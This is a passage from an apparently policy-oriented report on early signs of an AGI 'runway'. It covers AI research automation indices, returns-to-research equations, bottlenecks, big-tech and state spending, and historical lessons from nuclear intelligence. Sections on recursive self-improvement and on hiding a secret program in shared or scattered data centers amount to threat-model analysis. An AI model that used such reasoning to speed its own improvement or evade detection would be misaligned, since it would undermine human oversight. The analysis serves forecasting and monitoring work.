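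This measure records who wrote the code but not who decided what to write. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 percent of code, engineers would become less than twice as productive as before, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. The share can also rise by at most another 20 points, whether research speeds up slightly or a hundredfold.

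Anthropic's newer R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the estimate would be much more credible if human raters checked a sample of the work.

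Even an accurate measure of AI's share of research could mislead, because the share can rise without AI replacing any human work. Anthropic describes Claude doing work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Suppose the staff still do 100 units of research and Claude leads 35 extra units. Claude's share is then 26 percent, although it has taken over none of the staff's work. Policymakers using the index as an alarm would need to know how much of it is extra work and how much replaces human researchers.

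In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so "intern" seems a fair description. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists the pace of experiments and the success rate for tasks of different lengths among OpenAI's other published metrics.

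All of these company figures are self-reported. The companies also have mixed motives, since rapid automation impresses investors but may worry regulators.

### Trials on research problems

Another approach is to test AI systems on research tasks. They are already very good at improving something that a computer can score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These gains depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they do not carry over to real training runs. The same models do much worse at complex debugging, where Cunningham and colleagues report low pass rates.

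In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

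This is the most informative of Anthropic's trials about an AGI runway, because Anthropic came close to buying a research result by paying for agents' time. At roughly $22 per agent-hour, a large budget could pay for many such attempts in parallel. It is unclear how many of the remaining problems on the way to AGI have a score that agents can work toward.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The trend is informative, but because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was weak, it does not show that Claude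 has better judgment than the staff. On 127 moments when the human choice was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the comparisons.

Trials outside the big companies have had mixed results. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who ran four autonomous research attempts and found weaknesses in both judgment and execution.

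### How much faster the research is going

These trials measure what AI systems can do, which is separate from how much the systems speed up the people and companies that use them. The measured speedup gets smaller as the measure gets closer to research progress.

| Quantity | Gain | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8-fold | Company records |
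| Output of Anthropic research staff with Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | About 4-fold | Median estimate in a poll of 130 employees |
| Output of technical workers with AI, early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | Self-reports in a METR survey |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, August 2026 | Less than 2-fold | Company's own judgment |

The last row comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI makes its research significantly faster, but it does not yet believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had already said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain, and that it expected the real effect in March to be somewhat below fourfold. People are poor judges of their own speedup. When METR ran a trial with early-2025 tools,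 experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower with AI assistance, a result that Quartz still cited in 2026. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is still reason to distrust self-reports.

Code volume has grown faster than research has progressed, partly because other steps in research have not sped up. At Anthropic, people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, so review became a bottleneck.

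It is also unclear how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observes, or roughly 40-fold. Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

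The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about how much progress depends on labor. If progress rises as a fixed power of research labor, Greenblatt's guess implies a power of about 0.43 and Anthropic's estimate about 0.19. By the spending-share rule from the previous section, staff would take 43 percent of the research budget on Greenblatt's view and 19 percent on Anthropic's. Epoch AI's figures for 2025, given earlier, put staff at no more than about 41 percent of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and research compute. A real fourfold gain would speed up progress by 80 percent on Greenblatt's view and by 30 percent on Anthropic's, and both are consistent with the company's statement that its pace has not doubled. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reaches a similar judgment for the whole field, that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive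 but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Returns to research effort

A one-time speedup would bring AGI closer, but an intelligence explosion requires the speedup to feed on itself. Better AI systems add research labor, while each further improvement tends to take more labor to find. Chan and colleagues compare these effects with an equation that economists often use for innovation:

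dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how much extra progress comes from more labor at a given time, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

g = E^λ / A^β

If β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, labor has to increase. Each doubling of labor multiplies the numerator by 2^λ, enough to sustain λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If software quality has historically doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research labor, r is 1.4.

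Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so labor grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives

g = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

When r is below 1, λ is smaller than β, and growth slows as software improves because the extra researchers don't find enough improvements to make up for the growing difficulty. When r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, so growth speeds up. When r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant pace.

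The difference is large even over a short run of improvements. The table covers nine doublings of software quality, the first of which takes 4.5 months. The first row assumes λ is 0.7 and β is 1.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings | Final pace compared with the initial pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 23 percent longer | 8.9 years | About one-sixth |
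| 1.0 | The same | 3.4 years | The same |
| 1.4 | 24 percent shorter | 1.4 years | About 11-fold |

The bottom row is Chan and colleagues' own calculation. They take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, progress would be ten times as fast as today about 17 months after AI systems take over all AI research, which has not happened yet. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

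The evidence for r is thin. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which may miss contributors from neighboring fields. Their estimates would also be too high if, as discussed earlier, some of the gains credited to better software came from more compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

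The timing also depends on other assumptions. A first doubling of 4.5 months is among the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. If efficiency instead triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speedup takes about 29 months. It is also doubtful that labor grows in proportion to A when software gains make models smarter instead of cheaper to run. One brilliant researcher may accomplish more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case proportional growth would understate the effect.

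### Bottlenecks

The calculation assumes that only research labor limits progress, and the most obvious objection is that compute may limit it too. As described earlier, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need to grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. More efficient algorithms would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. But they would also let developers train proportionally stronger models, which would need larger experiments, so efficiency alone would not solve the problem.

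Data limits progress in some fields much more than in others. Reinforcement learning reduces the dependence on human text wherever a computer can check the result quickly. AI research is well suited to this, since an agent can change code, run it and see whether training improved. Biology is less suited, because results come from slow and expensive physical work.

This could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI systems rapidly get better at optimizing algorithms without improving much at the broader skills that AGI requires. Measures of automation would then rise steeply and could set off a false runway alarm. The alarm's design would still have to account for narrow progress, because a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, and the gains would then spread to broader skills.

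Tasks that are hard to automate raise a similar difficulty. By Amdahl's law, if people must still do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. Even if that is true of past progress, those rare ideas may determine when AGI arrives. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the limit set by the remaining human tasks, but they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Slow steps such as long training runs could also limit the speedup.

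Some gains also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on AI chips is 50 percent efficient, as in one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, perfecting it can only double its speed. AI systems could make quick progress on such problems and then stall, which for a few months would look like the start of an explosion.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask what is happening now, before full automation. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with human labor, compute and other outside inputs held fixed, is

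(return to research) × (research gain per capability point) × (capability points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This return corresponds to r, except that it counts growth in compute as well as labor, and a value of 1 is exactly the boundary between fading and accelerating. The last term is the 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the previous section. The condition therefore holds if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

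A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point adds 15 percent to research productivity, those 0.065 points add about 1 percent, which is enough to produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency. If each point adds less than 15 percent, the gains shrink with each round of the loop.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI had no effect on productivity at the start. For the end, they use the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, which they consider very likely too high. Compounded evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point. The threshold is 15 percent per point, which would have required about a ninefold gain, so they conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was not under way.

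The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that productivity rose evenly across all sixteen points. If productivity had stayed flat over the first eight points and then quadrupled over the next eight, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. But if the true overall gain was only twofold, the average falls to about 4 percent per point. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues rely on the same analysis when they judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

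The two analyses are therefore compatible. One suggests that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself on average through early 2026, and the other that it could become very strong once AI does all the research. Neither can be used to date the change from weak to strong feedback. An alarm for that change could be based on estimates of the research gain per capability point, made separately for each new model.

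### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who build these systems see evidence that outsiders do not. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the source of the milestones mentioned earlier. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, although 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

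The main division was between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. The two groups disagree about whether the runway is open, and the company researchers' closeness to the evidence does not settle the question. They have watched earlier objections fail, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Academics told the interviewers that skepticism is part of their culture and that raising the subject can damage a career.

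Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out ideas and coming up with them, and often expected coming up with them to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which Anthropic's test of next steps is meant to measure.

The study helps explain researchers' opinions but doesn't reliably measure how common each one is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews also took place before the coding agents of late 2025 changed many programmers' minds. Repeating them every few months with the same people would show whether the skeptics are changing their views and which evidence persuaded them.

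### What companies would need to report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standardized indicators to officials and independent auditors. To judge whether an explosion is likely, officials would need to know how far compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks hold research back. They would also need to know how research spending is split among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve estimates of r. To detect the start of an explosion, they would need to know what fraction of research contributions AI produces and how fast algorithms improve. The indicators also cover how companies oversee AI systems doing research, where they use them in high-stakes research decisions, and which incidents have occurred.

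*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) turns such requests into specific metrics and sorts them by how hard they are to collect. Companies could easily report how many researchers they employ, how they distribute their compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work. The paper recommends that governments receive sensitive items in confidence, perhaps only as totals for the whole industry. Compute distribution and capital share matter most for measuring a runway, because they show whether money is replacing scarce talent.

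Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking time horizons, scores on privately held tests, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They want laboratories to monitor automation internally in a standard format, so that the laboratories could share results quickly if coordination became necessary. They note that companies may not do this voluntarily, because the first to report may help its competitors or attract regulators. They therefore propose joint commitments or agreements that a government would help arrange.

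If companies do not report how much of their AI research is automated, outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues expect to be "far less reliable". Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep systems capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes public knowledge of AI research automation as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

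The visible signs could also have several causes. If a company releases a much better model after four months instead of eight, the cause could be automated research, a larger training run or an earlier release date. If it stops hiring researchers, AI may be doing their work, or the company may be short of money. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know how much compute the company uses to run AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this. They would also like a randomized trial of how much productivity rises with extra model capability. A company could run one by giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, but an outsider would have to wait until the newest model was released.

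## Reading the behavior of companies and governments

Outsiders cannot see most of what AI companies know about their own research. Much of the companies' behavior is visible, however, and Levin and Maas use it as indirect evidence in their sixth signal. People with private information about how close AGI is will take it into account when they decide what to fund, whom to hire, what to classify and what to stop publishing, so their decisions reveal some of what they know.

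The behavior of companies and governments can suggest that the runway is open or that it isn't. Levin and Maas suggest that if scientists at a top laboratory admit they wouldn't know how to use a vastly larger budget, they probably don't see how to divide the remaining work. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more money has probably found ways to use it. A government that starts putting opaque funding into partnerships with private companies may have concluded that the runway is open. In each case the change in behavior matters, because continued secrecy at a company that has always been secretive provides no new information.

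A change in a company's or government's behavior is strong evidence of an open runway only if the change would be much more likely with one than without one. Few changes easily meet that standard, because companies also raise money, hire people and stop talking about their work for ordinary commercial reasons, and governments fund technology for many purposes.

### What a sprint would cost now

In 2020, spending looked like the clearest of these signals because Levin and Maas thought only a state could afford a sprint. The Manhattan Project's spending peaked at 0.4 percent of American GDP, a share the Apollo program also reached. In 2020, that share was about $80 billion a year. Ordinary scientific megaprojects cost far less, with the ITER fusion reactor averaging just under $2 billion a year and the International Space Station $11 billion to $15 billion. The compute used to train GPT-3 had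 cost an estimated $12 million.

The same share of GDP, 0.4 percent, is now about $130 billion. American GDP ran at an annual rate of $32.475 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before adjusting for inflation, which would raise the figure to about $132 billion.

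Individual companies now spend more than that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the latest plans for capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Share of US GDP | Multiple of $130 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.68% | 1.7 |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 0.60–0.63% | 1.5–1.6 |
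| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.42–0.45% | 1.0–1.1 |
| All four | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% | 5.5–5.7 |

Next year's totals may be much higher. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee.

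In 2020 the $80 billion figure roughly agreed with the other definition of a sprint, 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. The two definitions no longer agree. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's costs are close to $40 billion a year, so a program with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would have only about three times the resources of one leading company. A program with ten times Anthropic's resources would take 1.2 percent of GDP, and one with a hundred times would take about 12 percent.

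The difference affects how much time a government could save. Suppose again that AGI is ten years away and that 72 percent of the work can be divided. Ten times the resources would cut the wait to 3.5 years, but $130 billion would cut it only to about five. If just 22 percent can be divided, $130 billion would leave a wait of about 8.5 years, which is too slow to count as a sprint. A government that copied the Manhattan Project's budget in 2026 might therefore not get a sprint.

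### Why data centers are not a sprint

Most of this capital spending serves customers. Amazon's cloud business grew 39 percent in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua. Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Meta uses its machines to run social networks as well as to train models.

Spending on research compute, the part that most resembles a sprint, is much smaller. The Tom's Hardware estimate of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026, doubled to cover a full year, is about 9 percent of $130 billion. The companies also compete with one another, so their combined budgets include a good deal of duplicated research.

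Their aims differ too. A government in a sprint would spend almost any amount to save time, while a company has to keep its investors. A company's sprint is weaker because its shareholders can stop it. The market value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their third-quarter spending, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 13 percent.

The spending is still informative because it now strains the companies' finances, so their executives risk much more by spending than by making predictions in interviews. A Turkish financial site's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) found that the four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost exactly the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after investing. Alphabet and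 Meta bought back none of their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Those two companies, Amazon, Microsoft and the software company Oracle also issued a total of $218 billion of bonds.

Sarma and colleagues call such investment an implicit forecast. They compare it with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. The four companies now plan to invest that much every six hours. But an investor can profit from a data center without AGI, as long as customers pay for existing AI. The spending therefore shows strong confidence in demand but provides much less evidence about the runway.

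Changes in spending can also mislead in the other direction. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, and Fitzgerald reports that the cause was late delivery of capacity from other companies. With an alarm based on spending alone, policymakers could mistake such a cut for a loss of confidence in AI.

Private spending causes false alarms in a warning system meant to detect state involvement. In 2020, an annual budget of $80 billion would have been good evidence that a state was involved, but four companies now spend more than that each year for their own reasons.

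The second is that a state program could go unnoticed amid the companies' spending. The four companies' nine-month spending rose by $239 billion between 2025 and 2026, almost twice the cost of a Manhattan-scale program for a year. Even public counts are too imprecise to expose a program of moderate size. Fitzgerald's total for the same nine months is over $515 billion, at least $18 billion above the Turkish site's. That gap is larger than the annual cost of the F-35 program, one of the most expensive weapons programs in history, which is about $16 billion on the projection that Levin and Maas cite.

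Tracking who controls the chips would give a better warning. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a government project to work through defense contracts or a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. Such a project might buy few chips itself. The signs of it would be contracts that give the government first claim on computing capacity, rival laboratories merging their research, and companies turning away paying customers without explaining why.

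### American announcements and budgets

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would each invest "many hundreds of billions" of dollars, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Amazon's $220 billion is getting close to that. He also predicted that an American government AGI project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. Private spending has moved toward his forecast much faster than public spending has.

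American officials have been quicker to compare AI programs to the Manhattan Project than to fund them on that scale. The 2024 proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was only a recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites it as part of a growing call for government involvement, but warns that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to build an AI platform for scientific research. His executive order compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it could not appropriate money.

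The sums the government committed in 2025 were small by comparison. In July, Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million for AI models. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these come to at most $950 million, or 0.7 percent of a Manhattan-scale year. The money was for scientific and military applications of AI, and building AGI was not a stated goal.

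Stargate, a data-center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, is much larger. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* calls it a step toward a Manhattan Project for AGI, and notes that its committed yearly investment was about $100 billion, or roughly 0.4 percent of GDP at the time. However, the money is private, and the partners' commitment was only an announcement. The president endorsed Stargate, but the government did not decide to fund it, so counting it as a state program would be a mistake.

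Secret budgets could hide a small AGI program more easily than a Manhattan-scale one. The United States disclosed $106 billion of intelligence spending for fiscal year 2024, less than the $130 billion a year that a Manhattan-scale program would cost. The defense budget is larger, but diverting that much from it would leave visible gaps elsewhere. A $5 billion program would be far easier to hide, and it could still matter if the government used the money to direct research on machines that companies had already bought.

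### Is China sprinting?

For China, 0.4 percent of GDP would be roughly $75 billion to $80 billion a year at market exchange rates. The state has put money and authority behind AI. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 the state created a third investment fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Levin and Maas thought an observer should notice this kind of nationalistic turn in research policy.

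*America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, Chinese officials might learn that the runway was open as soon as American companies did, and could start a sprint with stolen results. The claim comes from writers arguing for a larger government role in securing these laboratories. Espionage is also weak evidence of a sprint, because a state would want its rivals' commercial and military secrets whether or not AGI was near.

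The evidence against a sprint is somewhat stronger. Even if China spent the whole chip fund within five years, it would spend less than $10 billion a year, spread across an entire industry. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is meant to spread AI through factories, services and public administration, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. This is what a government would do if it saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

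Chinese companies also behave as though they are competing for customers. Several leading ones publish their models' weights, the numerical values that let anyone run a model, which would be an odd choice for a state trying to keep a decisive lead. Their budgets are also modest. MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research compute at a combined rate of less than $600 million a year in 2025. Larger firms spend far more, but the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba pledged in 2025 to invest over three years averages about 8 percent of Amazon's yearly figure.

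Access to chips is another obstacle. American rules forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although LaC News24 notes that they do not prevent those companies from using such chips remotely. Renting foreign machines would be risky for a secret state program, because their owners could cut off the service and might notice what the customer was doing.

These facts fit a broad industrial policy better than an AGI sprint, but they are much weaker evidence against a small secret program. A government could encourage companies to publish their models while a few hundred researchers worked in secret on something else, and neither the companies' budgets nor their publications would reveal that work.

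### What silence revealed in 1942

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh. He wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded to his 1940 discovery, made with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. He found no response. American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear fission, and the physicists who used to write about it had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

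He was right, and his method was sound. Suppose the missing authors normally published 20 papers on fission every six months. If each paper appeared independently, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e^−20, or about two in a billion, so coincidence could not explain the silence. Commercial secrecy could not explain it either, because fission had no product to protect. Many physicists had moved to radar work during the war, but that would not have stopped papers on one subject so completely.

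But American physicists had started withholding fission papers in 1940, before the full-scale American effort, which Aschenbrenner dates to December 1941. Flyorov had therefore detected scientists' belief that a bomb might be possible, which came before the decision to build one. An observer who tracked government budgets in 1940 would have seen almost nothing. The physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research, about $135,000 in today's dollars, after months of waiting.

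Soviet spies had also obtained British documents about the bomb in 1941, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), so it is hard to know how much Flyorov's letter changed. An inference like Flyorov's may be most useful for deciding where an intelligence service should look.

Silence from an AI company is much weaker evidence. When OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety. A closer parallel to 1942 would be if rival companies and university researchers all stopped publishing on one subject, such as how models might keep learning after training, within a few months of each other. An observer would still have to check whether a single company had hired all of those researchers.

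### How the Allies misread Germany

The Allies had clues that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. After occupying Norway, Germany demanded more heavy water, which is useful in nuclear reactors, from a plant there. Germany had only a modest research program on reactors, but the clues were equally consistent with a large bomb program.

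In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and did not begin a crash program. The Americans became confident of this only in late 1944, when the Alsos scientific intelligence mission captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the fear of a German bomb had helped drive the Manhattan Project for years. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. A crash program started in response to a false alarm may therefore continue after the alarm is known to be false.

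A method like Flyorov's pointed to the right answer much earlier. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist on the British bomb project, studied lists of lectures at German universities during the war. He later recalled that most physicists seemed to be teaching their usual subjects in their usual places. That was evidence against a crash program, which would have needed many of them. This evidence was not conclusive, because a few important people might still have been working in secret, and the Allies had more to fear from missing a German bomb than from wasting money.

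American intelligence later made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. The CIA thought 1953 the most probable year for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Experienced analysts misjudged both the German and Soviet programs, even though building a bomb required mines, reactors and factories. Much of the work in an AI program would leave fewer physical traces.

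### What could give away a secret program

A large new data center is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip, widely used to train AI models since 2023, draws up to 700 watts, and the surrounding servers, networks and cooling roughly double that. A hundred thousand H100s therefore need about 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the construction site, the substation and the cooling equipment. Construction usually takes a year or more, so discovering the site could give other governments some warning before the research begins.

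Observers can track chips through customs records and suppliers. The most advanced chips are easier to count because only a few companies can make them, but smugglers and shell companies can hide where they go after they leave the factory. Researchers who join a secret program may also stop publishing, miss conferences or delete their professional profiles. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few hundred core researchers suggests that the number who join could be small. It may shrink further as AI systems take over more research, and a program that automated most of its work would lose one of its most visible features.

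Published assessments suggest that it is easier to find facilities than to learn what happens inside them. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes between detecting unauthorized data centers and detecting unauthorized training. For observers with little or no access to a country, it lists satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, and describes ways to evade each. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons. That conclusion assumes inspectors and agreed methods, which someone observing a secret program from outside would not have.

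A program would be hardest to find if it used well-known buildings. A government could take over part of a commercial data center, and the power use, heat and outward appearance would hardly change. It could also spread the work over many sites, as Levin and Maas point out. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would need about 14 megawatts per site, which is unremarkable for a data center. Training one model across distant sites is slower and more complicated, so a state that hid its program this way would lose some of the time it was trying to save.

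In 2020 Levin and Maas took the lack of credible rumors as a sign that no secret sprint to AGI was under way. The absence of rumors is less useful as a sign now that companies keep much more of their work private. Rumors of breakthroughs have also become so common that a new one is little evidence of anything. People with direct knowledge of a program remain the most promising source, since they can reveal its purpose as well as its existence, but policymakers can't control whether or when they come forward.

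### Hype, imitation and mutual misreading

Behavior is useful evidence only when it reflects something the actor knows. Companies that need capital have reason to act as though AGI is close, and so do agencies and contractors that want larger budgets. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts. A forecast helps a company raise money, and the money seems to confirm the forecast even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

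A company may also copy its competitors' investments because it fears what would happen if one of them reached transformative AI first, even if it considers that unlikely. Sarma and colleagues also note that a few very rich companies have little else as attractive to spend their money on. Either reason would lead to enormous investment even without an open runway.

An analyst who mistakes imitation for independent evidence can badly overestimate the chance that the runway is open. Suppose she puts that chance at 10 percent, and considers a company twice as likely to double its spending if the runway is open. If one company does so, her estimate should rise to 18 percent. If five companies do so, each acting on its own evidence, the combined factor is 2^5, or 32, and her estimate should rise to 78 percent. If four of them merely followed the first, it should stay at 18 percent, even though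 the public figures would look the same.

Governments can mislead each other in the same way. Suppose one receives a doubtful report about AGI and quietly increases its funding. Its rival notices, assumes that the increase reflects secret knowledge, and starts its own program. The first government then takes the rival's program as confirmation of the original report. Both may end up nearly certain that the runway is open on the basis of one doubtful report. Levin and Maas recommend that observers who see unusual behavior ask, "What do they know that we don't?" In this case the answer is "nothing", but neither government can easily find that out.

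An analyst can reduce the error by recording who moved first and what independent evidence each actor could have had. Later moves should count for less, especially when they follow a rival's announcement. The most informative behavior is costly, hard to explain commercially and different from what everyone else is doing. A company that gave up profitable customers to free its chips for research would deserve more attention than one that raised its budget after four others had.

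## Testing the indicators and setting a threshold

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check whether the indicators correctly warn of it. Analysts can still test them on older research programs whose outcomes are known, and on the recent history of AI.

### Nuclear physics and Strategic Computing

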